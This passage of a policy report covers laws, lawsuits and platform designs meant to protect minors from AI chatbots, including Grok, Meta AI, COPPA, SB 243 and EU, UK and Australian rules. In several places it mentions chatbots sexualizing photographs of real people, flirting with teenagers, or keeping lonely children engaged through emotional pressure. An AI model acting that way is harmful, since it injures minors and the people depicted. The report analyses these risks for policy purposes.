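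In the United States, California opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general demanded further action. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. The Oregon Department of Justice similarly accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe (*Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that sexual content involving minors has no place on X or in Grok. No court has ruled on either lawsuit.

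### Protecting the person in the picture

Virginia's complaint quotes instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. The statement about those words is literally true, but it left the chatbot to guess a real person's age from a few words and a photograph. Even dedicated face scans can't do that reliably for someone close to 18.

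A rule that doesn't depend on age would work better. The chatbot would refuse to sexualize a photograph of any real person, whoever asked. Adults could not make such edits of themselves either. A platform could allow these edits after checking that the requester is the person in the photograph, but it would have to collect more facial data, and someone might pass the check with a stolen selfie.

The attorneys general also want all X users to control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. For minors, the safer default would be to block edits. This setting protects only what people post from their own accounts, so a classmate could still upload a team photograph and ask Grok to edit it. The setting is therefore a useful addition to the refusal rule but can't replace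 it.

A chatbot's reply can also harm a minor who isn't the user. A teenager might ask a bot in the class group chat to write a cruel joke about a girl who isn't in the group. This could happen even if every member had the right age settings. A sensible rule would have the bot decline to sexualize or humiliate a private person but still help someone describe bullying to a teacher.

### How companies handle bots in groups

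OpenAI has the clearest rule, although ChatGPT is a standalone app. When the company introduced group chats for up to 20 people in November 2025, it said ChatGPT would reduce sensitive content for everyone if anyone in the group was under 18. Parents can turn off group chats for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. ChatGPT doesn't use members' personal memories in groups, which keeps it from repeating to the group what one member told it in private.

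Members can also bring Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI into group chats. My AI receives a signal indicating whether a user is a teenager. This works in a private chat, but in a group, a 25-year-old may ask a question while her 14-year-old cousin reads the answer.

The owner of a server, Discord's name for a community, can mark a channel as age-restricted, and developers can limit a bot's adult commands to such channels. The rules don't have to be recalculated whenever someone joins, but this approach depends on owners labelling channels honestly and on Discord knowing who is an adult. Discord's own chatbot, Clyde, answered in servers and group messages until the company shut it down in December 2023.

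### How many groups include a minor?

Suppose that 15 percent of a platform's users are minors and that groups form at random. The chance that a group of six contains only adults is 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent, so the chance that it includes at least one minor is about 62 percent. The last column of the table shows how often an adult in a group of each size would share the group with a minor.

| Members | Groups with at least one minor | Adults who share the group with a minor |
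|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | 48% | 39% |
| 6 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 80% | 77% |
| 20 | 96% | 95% |

Real groups don't form at random, because teenagers form groups with school friends, adults form groups with colleagues, and the two mix mainly in families, sports clubs and gaming communities. Suppose there are 100 groups of six, of which 70 contain only adults, 10 contain only minors, and 20 are mixed, with an average of 1.5 minors each. Minors still make up 15 percent of the members, but only 30 of the groups include one. Among adult members, 18 percent share a group with a minor, compared with 56 percent under random mixing.

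A rule for groups with minors would therefore probably affect far fewer adults than the random calculation suggests. Large open communities may be closer to the random case, because members often join without knowing one another. Platforms could measure this in their own groups, although the result would depend on the ages they have on file.

### Three policies for mixed groups

#### The youngest member sets the rules

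This is close to OpenAI's policy. Everyone sees the same answer, and the rule can protect a teenager the platform has mistaken for an adult, as long as it has correctly classed another teenager in the group. If the platform misses 10 percent of 16-year-olds and its errors are independent, then in a group with two 16-year-olds it would miss both only 1 percent of the time.

Classing adults as minors causes more problems than the opposite error. If the platform wrongly classed 10 percent of adults as minors, and one such member were enough to give the whole group teenage settings, 47 percent of groups of six adults (1 − 0.9⁶) would get those settings unnecessarily. A change in the bot's behaviour could also reveal a member's age. If the bot becomes more cautious as soon as "Alex" joins, the others may guess that Alex is under 18, which could help an adult looking for children.

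#### Each member sees a different answer

The platform could generate two versions of a reply and show each member the one for their age class. Adults would lose nothing, and minors would still get an answer. But an adult who quotes a joke from the adult version would show it to minors in the chat, and members who compare screens would learn who got the teenage version.

Separate answers work better in public threads, where most readers never discuss the reply with one another. A platform can hide a reply meant for adults from minors there, as it does with other age-gated posts. The flaw Ofcom found on X shows that such gates can fail. Hiding a picture from young readers also doesn't help a child who appears in it.

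#### No bot in mixed groups

This policy is the easiest to explain, and it prevents a bot from giving an adult answer in front of a teenager if the platform has everyone's age right. In the invented example, 20 of the 100 groups would lose the bot. A family planning a holiday would lose it, and so would a gaming community full of strangers. Members might then leave out a younger brother to get the bot back. If the bot disappeared when someone joined, that would also reveal their age even more clearly than a change in tone.

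Applying the teenage rules in every group, whatever the members' ages, would avoid most of these problems. Adults who wanted something else could use a private chat. Nobody could then infer a member's age from the bot's behaviour, and errors in age classification would matter less. All-adult groups would lose some legitimate uses, such as discussing drug addiction in a support group, so the rules should leave room for frank health information. If a platform offers an adult setting for groups, it should require every member to ask for it and pass a strong age check.

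### The Messenger Kids flaw

Under any of these policies, the platform has to check every member. Facebook failed to do so in Messenger Kids, which was supposed to let children talk only to people their parents had approved. In July 2019, The Verge reported that thousands of children had ended up in group chats with unapproved users. Facebook closed the affected chats and notified parents.

The app applied the approval rule properly to one-on-one chats. But in a group, the child who started the chat could invite anyone approved to talk to that child, even if the other children's parents had never approved that person. For example, if Anna could talk to Ben and Carl, she could put them in one group even though Ben's parents had never approved Carl.

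A group of six contains 15 pairs of people. Checking only the pairs that include the child who started the group covers five and leaves ten unchecked. In a group of ten, it leaves 36 unchecked.

When someone in a group chat calls the chatbot, the platform should check that every other member is allowed to use it and that no teenage member's parent has switched it off. It should check again whenever someone joins, before the new member can see the bot's earlier messages.

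## What do US laws and court orders require?

The main federal children's privacy law covers only children under 13, and it limits the data a company collects, not what its chatbot tells a child. Most US rules on how chatbots must treat teenagers therefore come from the states. The Meta consent judgment makes many changes to Facebook and Instagram but has no rules for chatbots.

### COPPA and the under-13 line

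COPPA, a 1998 federal law, requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to online services directed to children, and to any other online service whose operator actually knows that a user is under 13. Personal information includes names, photographs, voice recordings and identifiers used to recognize a device over time, so a chatbot on a social platform will almost always collect some when it talks to a child.

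Instagram doesn't admit under-13s, and Meta treats it as a general-audience service, so its duties under COPPA depend largely on what Meta knows about under-13 users. In June 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met its notice and consent requirements, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. She left the dispute over what Meta knew about its under-13 users for trial, but the parties settled before the court resolved it.

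A chatbot makes it harder for a company to claim it didn't know a user was a child. A feed gives the platform only hints about age, but a girl may tell a chatbot that she is 11, and the platform then has her statement on its servers. The company could argue that it didn't know because no employee read the message, but that argument would be weaker if its software had used the message to make the chatbot's answers more childlike.

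Even full compliance would leave large gaps in children's protection. A platform that had a parent's consent to collect a 10-year-old's data could satisfy COPPA while its chatbot flirted with the child. COPPA wouldn't require that consent for a 13-year-old.

#### The "mixed audience" category

The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule defines a "mixed audience" service as one that is directed to children but doesn't have them as its main audience. A platform with users of every age is not automatically in this category.

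Under COPPA, a service directed mainly to children has to treat every user as a child. A mixed audience service may ask for users' ages and apply COPPA's protections only to those under 13. It has to ask before it collects other personal information and in a neutral way, without suggesting an adult birthday.

Part of a service can count as directed to children, based on factors such as its subject matter and use of animated characters. A cartoon dragon that tells bedtime stories, for example, could be a child-directed part of a general social platform. Under the mixed audience category, the platform could then ask for the user's age before the chat began.

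An embedded chatbot can start with account data, so the platform might already have given the dragon chatbot a boy's name and viewing history before it asks his age. The platform should therefore establish his age before connecting the data. If he answers that he is nine, the platform also learns that it has a nine-year-old account holder, and it can't act on that knowledge only within the chatbot.

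#### YouTube and labels for children's content

In September 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle a COPPA case with the FTC and New York. The regulators alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels for advertising without parental consent. The settlement required YouTube to build a system that lets channel owners mark their content as directed to children. YouTube now treats data from anyone watching a marked video as a child's, and turns off comments and personalized ads. In 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos it had failed to mark properly.

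A platform could ask the creators of AI characters for the same label, which would work for the dragon. But a character's content, unlike a video's, can change after it is labelled, because its replies depend on what the user writes. The label also identifies a young audience by subject, and a general assistant has no fixed subject. Meta AI may explain fractions to a nine-year-old and mortgages to her mother. Labelling the whole assistant as children's content would protect the daughter's data, but the mother would lose personalization she may want.

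### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The law applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available to a user in California, whether in a standalone app or on a social platform.

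Some duties apply regardless of the user's age. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have and publish a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how often they made such referrals.

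When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, even if no one could mistake it for a human. During continuing conversations, it must remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

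These duties are modest. A teenager who chatted for 2 hours and 46 minutes a day, the average on the Korean app Zeta, would never get a break reminder, even if she did all of it in one sitting. The sexual content rule is also much narrower than Meta's own ban on romantic role-play. A chatbot could probably tell a 14-year-old that it loved her and describe kissing her without breaking the sexual content rule.

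The second group of duties applies only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. SB 243 doesn't require operators to check ages, so a 14-year-old registered as 20 gets only the protections that apply to all users. The Meta consent judgment may indirectly strengthen the state law, because once Meta has classed a user as a teenager under the judgment, it would struggle to argue that it didn't know she was a minor when she opened a chat.

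A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. If a user whom the operator knew to be a minor showed that she was harmed by 40 long sessions without a reminder, and a court counted each session as a violation, she could claim at least $40,000. Neither COPPA nor the Meta consent judgment gives families this right to sue.

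#### Does it cover a general assistant?

SB 243's wording suggests that it usually covers an assistant in a social platform's inbox, because its definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it. Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI can hold personal conversations and return to them later. JCOTS likewise advises against treating chatbots sold as companions separately.

The law's exceptions don't fit an assistant like Meta AI well. One covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but Meta AI also chats with users about breakups. Another covers video game characters that can discuss only the game. A third covers standalone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

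An operator could still argue that its assistant provides information and does not sustain relationships. This argument would be stronger for a bot that answers single questions in public threads and remembers nothing about the asker than for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. An operator that wanted to stay outside the law could therefore remove memory and emotional language, which would also make the assistant less likely to encourage attachment.

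In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He was concerned that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

### Other states

More than 30 states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed one by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the laws included provisions specifically for minors. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, covers users of every age and requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. A platform that operates nationally may find it easier to show everyone the strictest version of each reminder than to vary the reminders by state.

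Virginia sent its two bills, HB 635 and SB 796, for study instead of passing them. The state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommended reintroducing legislation, but to regulate design features, such as those that prolong conversations, rather than content. It also wanted companies to disclose more about safety, because a lack of public data had delayed action on social media. JCOTS acknowledged that there is still little scientific evidence that such design features cause harm across the population, but judged that the extreme harms already on record justified acting.

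States can also use older laws against deception. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta AI Studio and Character.AI over allegations that they misled people into thinking their chatbots were mental health tools (Capriel, 2025, *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*). In such a case, the state has to show that the company misled people, but a chatbot that openly flirts with a teenager may be harmful without deceiving anyone.

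### Congress, the White House and the FTC

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order discouraging states from passing burdensome AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override them but not child safety protections. Several states focused on minors partly because of that exemption, according to JCOTS.

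Congress can override a state law and a court can strike it down, but an executive order can't repeal it by itself. The child-safety exemption leaves some uncertainty for mixed-age platforms. A rule that applies only to minors' chats is plainly about child safety, but if a state required every user to pass an age check, someone could call that a general burden on AI companies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Their original bill would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for every chatbot user. The ban would cover chatbots "designed" to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, among other things, whereas SB 243 covers those "capable" of meeting social needs. Meta could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply to Meta AI because it built the product as an assistant, even if many teenagers use it as a friend.

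The Youth AI Privacy Act targets features such as unprompted messages instead of banning AI companions outright. A congressional committee advanced a broader children's safety bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, in March 2026, but the bill then stalled, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). The Colorado Attorney General joined a coalition opposing another broad bill, the KIDS Act, and called for stronger protections.

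In September 2025, the FTC used a separate information-gathering power to order Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots' effects on minors, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law, but they could produce internal figures on teenagers' use that surveys can't provide.

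### The Meta consent judgment as a whole

Thirty-three states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, used features that induced compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without consent. The trial opened on 18 August 2026. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that four of the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. Meta settled in the second week of the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

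The settlement includes 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the Northern Mariana Islands, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). Texas reached a separate agreement with Meta, worth $1.05 billion to $1.335 billion.

#### Payments

News reports gave three totals that cover different things. According to ComplexDiscovery, the $16.7 billion figure comes from the court filing, and the $17.1 billion figure adds about $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that obtained Facebook users' data. Meta's figure of roughly $18 billion also includes Texas.

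Meta owes about $5.3 billion of that $18 billion only if its competitors accept similar time limits and age checks, and those with annual profits above $10 billion also make comparable payments. The agreement names Snap, TikTok and YouTube as the main competitors. If they all comply, the time limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram falls from two hours to one, and the night block grows from six hours to nine.

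The first guaranteed payment was due by 26 September 2026, and the rest are due each January, according to PPC Land. States may spend the money on crisis lines and other purposes. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion over ten years, and its legislature and governor will decide how to use much of it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

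#### Term, auditor and release

Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but the two-hour limit lasts five unless competitors adopt comparable terms. An independent auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and staff communications, and reports to a committee of up to six attorney general offices. The public gets summaries. The audits end after the fifth final report, so the states will have to find violations without them for roughly the second half of the ten-year term.

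Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the judgment. Individuals, schools and other government bodies can still bring their own claims, JURIST reports. According to the Daily Journal, hundreds of school districts and individuals are already suing Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok, and the next test trial is scheduled for February 2027. Those plaintiffs may ask for the records that Meta produces for the auditor.

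The states released COPPA claims over data used to detect children under 13, but that release doesn't bind the FTC or cover data used for advertising or optimizing algorithms. The release also wouldn't cover Meta using an 11-year-old's messages to train or personalize a chatbot, because the purpose would not be to remove her from the platform.

A company can agree to rules that a state could not easily impose by law. Calvert reports criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. EFF objects that Meta has given up its free-speech defences and that states could now press it to hide posts about sexual health from teenagers. States that want chatbot rules for companies that refuse to settle will probably have to defend those rules against the same First Amendment argument.

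### What the judgment leaves out

#### Direct messages

The judgment's time limits don't cover direct messaging. EFF points out that teenagers can still send messages during the midnight to 6 a.m. block. ComplexDiscovery says competitors that adopt matching limits may leave out messaging too. There are good reasons to exempt it. For example, a 15-year-old who has used up her two hours may still need to ask her brother for a lift home.

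But Meta AI is in the same inbox. If a conversation with it counts as messaging, a block meant to protect sleep would close a teenager's feed at 2 a.m. while still letting her talk to a chatbot that is always available. A supervising parent sees messaging time as a separate figure, but that figure could combine time with friends and time with Meta AI.

In November 2026, Meta began testing Direct, a separate Instagram messaging app for teenagers. According to *Meta launches messaging app for teens* (Hutchinson, 2026), users can draw on their chats, add stickers and voice effects, and read the short notes in the Instagram inbox. Hutchinson suggests that the app could reduce the effect of teenage social media bans on Meta, and that Meta is launching it now mainly because of Snapchat's difficulties.

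A messaging-only app fits the exclusion. Time spent in private chats there would presumably not count towards the two-hour limit, just as it wouldn't inside Instagram. It is less clear whether time spent on notes would count, since a user can post a note for many people at once, which is closer to a feed. If Meta puts its assistant in Direct, teenagers will be able to talk to a chatbot there all night without reaching any limit in the judgment.

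#### Chatbots

The section of the judgment that sets out Meta's duties contains no rule for chatbots. It doesn't ban romantic role-play with minors, require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI, or set a crisis procedure. Some general provisions are similar to such rules, but their wording suits people and posts better than chatbots.

| Provision | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Teenagers get limited access to accounts that regularly share inappropriate content, or whose name, photo or bio suggests it | An AI character with a sexual bio could qualify. One with a plain bio that becomes sexual only in private chats would be hard to fit in |
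| Supervising parents get the usernames of "individuals messaging the Teen User" | An AI character has a username but is not obviously an individual |
| Supervising parents get notices of repeated searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | A teenager who tells Meta AI the same thing has not made a search |
| Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours | A chatbot's message could count as content, but the teenager has to report it |

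Meta already alerts parents about chats with Meta AI, which goes further than the judgment's notice about searches, but that provision would not stop Meta from ending those alerts.

The judgment's definition of new social platforms also excludes products whose main function is a chatbot. The stricter time limits take effect for Meta only after its competitors, including qualifying new platforms, adopt them. Because of the exclusion, a popular companion app can't delay the limits for Meta by refusing to adopt them. However, teenagers could also move much of their time from Instagram to such an app without bringing it under the industry standard.

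The timing and scope of the lawsuit probably explain much of this. The states sued in 2023, the year Meta released its first AI characters, and their allegations concerned feeds, notifications, filters and children's data. Adding chatbots would have meant negotiating over a product that was not the main subject of the evidence.

It is less clear whether the settling states can still sue Meta over its chatbots. Section IV.C.1.h refers to a letter from Colorado, beside a clause preserving the states' power to enforce the agreement. The letter could matter if it reserves claims about chatbots, but Colorado's public announcement of the settlement does not mention chatbots. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did say that day that "AI chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). His remark shows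 interest in such cases but does not establish that the agreement allows him to bring one against Meta.

### The New Mexico case

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already gone to trial alone. In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the penalty at $375 million, or $5,000 per violation, as Gioino reports. In August, the judge found that Meta had created a public nuisance and awarded another $567 million, bringing the total to about $942 million.

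In court, New Mexico also won a chatbot rule that the other states lack. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, described it to Gioino as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He had hoped the national settlement would match his state's protections, but he still called it real progress.

Meta's guidelines for contractors already banned romantic role-play with minors, so the court's ban may barely change how Meta AI answers teenagers today. The ban is still useful because Meta can't withdraw it, whereas the company can rewrite its internal standards without telling the public. If Meta loosened its rules again, New Mexico could take it back to court, but a state relying on the consent judgment would first have to find a provision that applied.

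In the same case, the state filed internal Meta messages, which Reuters reported on in January 2026. The messages showed that child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic AI characters, particularly ones that would pose as minors for adult users. Staff had also pushed for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but the company's AI leadership resisted. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. It announced a parental off switch for AI characters in October 2025, about a year and a half after those discussions.

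The messages show that people at Meta knew of the risk before the journalists' 2025 tests, but they don't show how many teenagers had such conversations. The ban protects only minors in New Mexico. In August, Torrez was drafting a state law that would extend child safety protections to AI chatbots and could also apply to companies he has not sued.

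## What do laws outside the United States require?

Australia bars 14-year-olds from holding accounts on the major social platforms, so they can't open an AI character in the inbox there. The European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom (UK) let them have accounts and regulate what the platforms do with those accounts. Brazil requires platforms to link their accounts to a parent's, and China regulates humanlike chatbots directly. The EU has proposed a minimum age for social media accounts and the UK has announced one, so the rules for 14-year-olds may soon change in both places.

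### The European Union

#### Article 28 and the 2025 guidelines

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for their privacy, safety and security. Micro and small companies are mostly exempt. The article also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, but doesn't require the platform to collect extra data to find out. A platform that declares itself adults-only still has these duties unless it takes effective steps to keep minors out.

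Article 28 sets no minimum age and does not mention chatbots. The detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which advise platforms on AI features as follows:

- Assess the risks to minors before making an AI feature available to them.
- Don't activate it automatically, or encourage minors to use it.
- Don't display a chatbot prominently, suggest it as a contact or group it with the minor's friends.
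- Let minors and their guardians opt out, and make the feature easy to turn off.
- Warn minors, for as long as they use it, that it differs from a human and can be wrong.
- Don't let it steer them towards purchases.

Snap pinned My AI in the inbox while calling it "off by default." The pinning would not satisfy these guidelines, because they treat a chatbot's prominence as a separate problem. Read literally, their advice against grouping chatbots with friends rules out the usual inbox placement for minors. A platform could instead put its assistant in a separate tab that a teenager has to open.

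The guidelines are much vaguer about what the chatbot may say than about its placement. It should be safe and suit the minor's "evolving capacities", but the guidelines have no specific rule on romantic role-play or crises. A platform could follow all the advice on placement, still offer a 14-year-old a flirtatious character, and argue that the character was safe.

Some of the Commission's general advice also affects chatbots. It wants platforms to review risks again whenever they integrate generative AI tools, turn off typing indicators by default, and keep push notifications off during minors' sleeping hours. Recommendation systems should prioritize what minors say they want to see, and should use signals such as viewing time only after the platform has assessed whether this is in the minor's best interests. A directory that ranks AI characters for teenagers purely by engagement would be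 hard to defend under this advice.

The Commission does not accept a stated birthday as adequate age assurance. For parts of a platform that only adults may use, it expects age verification, such as a planned EU app that proves someone is over 18 without revealing anything else. Platforms may use age estimation in the meantime if it works about as well. The Commission's example of poor practice is a platform with a minimum age of 13 that relies on its own age-estimation model that has a two-year margin of error. A company that closed its AI characters to minors because of the risks would therefore probably need stronger proof of adulthood in the EU than the Meta consent judgment requires.

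Following the European Commission's guidelines is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance, according to *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025). But the Commission uses them to assess compliance with Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, so a platform that pins a chatbot in teenagers' inboxes should expect to justify it. The Commission supervises the largest platforms, and national regulators supervise most of the others. The Commission is already investigating Grok under the Act. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

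Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, which store information and share it with the public at users' request. It probably wouldn't cover a standalone app in which people talk privately to the company's own chatbot. A chatbot embedded in a social platform is therefore under closer supervision than many companion apps.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to both kinds of chatbot. Article 50(1), in force since August 2026, requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the guidelines, the warning has to last throughout the conversation when the user is a minor.

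Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission says a chatbot that nudges children towards purchases could break this rule. A regulator would find it difficult to show that a single flirtatious chat was likely to cause significant harm, but would have a stronger case against a chatbot character that kept a lonely 13-year-old up every night by threatening to leave her.

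#### The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). Children under 13 could not have accounts at all. Those aged 13 and 14 could have limited accounts accessed through a parent's account (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*).

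The proposal would also require providers of AI companions that minors can use to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general chatbots, according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), so a company couldn't escape it by calling its product an assistant. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

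Roeingh asks how a provider could test for dependence, a harm that may only emerge over time. Current tests are too short to detect it. Regulators could more easily check for particular features, such as a character that acts hurt when the user says goodnight, but removing those features might not prevent dependence.

The largest platforms would have to submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor examine new products. Fines could reach 6 percent of global revenue. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, told Reuters that the Act would duplicate existing law and that records linking children to their parents would attract criminals. In *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13*, McNeil and Chan (2026) report that Simeon de Brouwer of the digital rights group EDRi objects that an age limit only delays children's exposure to a harmful business model. They also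 report that debate among the member states could take years.

On 11 November the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. Its approach to minors relies heavily on the KIDS Act, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Users could turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling, and companies could no longer sell minors loot boxes (virtual packages with unknown contents), according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). The KIDS Act matters more for AI characters because it directly addresses the simulated relationship.

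### The United Kingdom

#### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, when debate mostly concerned posts, messages and search results. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it is, or is part of, one of three kinds of service. User-to-user services let people share material with one another. Search services search more than one website or database. Pornography services publish pornographic material, including through a chatbot, and must use highly effective age checks.

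A chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Small changes in design can therefore bring a companion app under the Act:

| Design | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A standalone app with the company's own characters, no web search and no pornography | No |
| The same app, but users can publish characters for others to use | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
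| The same app, but several users can talk to a character together | Yes, as a user-to-user service |
| The same app, but the chatbot searches the web for its answers | Yes, as a search service |
| A chatbot inside a social platform | Yes, as part of a user-to-user service |

The rows on published characters and group chats are based on an open letter that Ofcom sent to companies in late 2024, partly because users had made chatbots of dead children. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* describes the letter.

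#### Private answers from the platform's own chatbot

The UK's Online Safety Act covers social platforms with embedded chatbots, but it is less clear which duties apply to what a chatbot writes in private. The Act's user-to-user duties mainly concern content from users. If a user posts a chatbot's answer, Ofcom treats it like any other post. But if the platform's own assistant gives a 14-year-old dieting instructions that nobody else sees, the company could argue that no user generated or shared them.

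One possible reply is that section 55(4)(a) of the Act counts material as a user's if it comes from software or an automated tool that the user applied. The test is who applied the tool rather than who controls it, according to Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*. A teenager who types a question has arguably applied the chatbot. But Ofcom said in its update on Grok that pictures and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are "not generally in scope", according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*. The Act therefore applies more clearly to a character that another user made than to the platform's own assistant.

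Where the duties apply, a platform that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and protect them from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These categories may not cover a chatbot character that tells a 14-year-old it loves her. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The pornography rules are easier to apply to companion services. Ofcom is investigating whether Novi, an AI character service with 100,000 to 300,000 monthly UK users, broke the age-check rules, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. But a breach would concern access to pornography, not the effects of companionship.

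#### Closing the gap

According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, the UK government announced in February 2026, after the Grok scandal, that it would seek powers to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT clearly within the Online Safety Act. It planned to apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. That would help with child sexual abuse material, but not with most of what worries parents about companion chatbots, which is legal. The powers would also change nothing for companies until ministers used them to make regulations.

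The UK has announced a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The ban would keep younger teenagers away from chatbots embedded in social media inboxes, but not necessarily from standalone chatbots. Data protection law applies to both kinds, as the My AI investigation showed.

### Australia

#### The minimum age for accounts

Since December 2025, Australian law has required the main social platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. Parents can't grant exceptions. The law penalizes companies, not children or their parents. According to LaCasse, the online safety regulator, eSafety, found in an August 2026 report that teenagers were getting around the ban fairly easily.

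A ban on social media accounts can shift a teenager's conversations with a chatbot to other services instead of ending them. A 14-year-old without an account can't open an inbox on the platform, so she can't use the chatbot there. But she may be able to read the chatbot's public replies if the platform shows them to visitors who haven't logged in. She can still have a WhatsApp account, because services used mainly for messaging are exempt, and Meta has put its assistant there too. She may also be able to use the assistant's own app or website.

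#### The eSafety codes

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect for chatbots on 9 March 2026, according to CADE's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots*. Industry drafted the codes, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, registered them after deciding they offered appropriate safeguards. The codes are legally enforceable, and a company that breaches a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$32 million).

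Australia's codes cover pornography, high-impact violence, and material that gives instructions for self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) explains that a chatbot must check users' ages if it can generate such material without appropriate safeguards. The company chooses the method and doesn't have to ask for a government ID. eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said in a release carried by Medianet (2026) that a companion chatbot can comply either by preventing sexually explicit material or by checking age. The chatbot must also provide crisis and mental health information.

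That choice means a companion app that blocks explicit material can admit a 14-year-old without checking her age, while a social platform has to keep her out even if its chatbot has stricter safeguards. The codes also don't address emotional dependence. Their list of restricted material doesn't cover a character that begs her every night not to log off.

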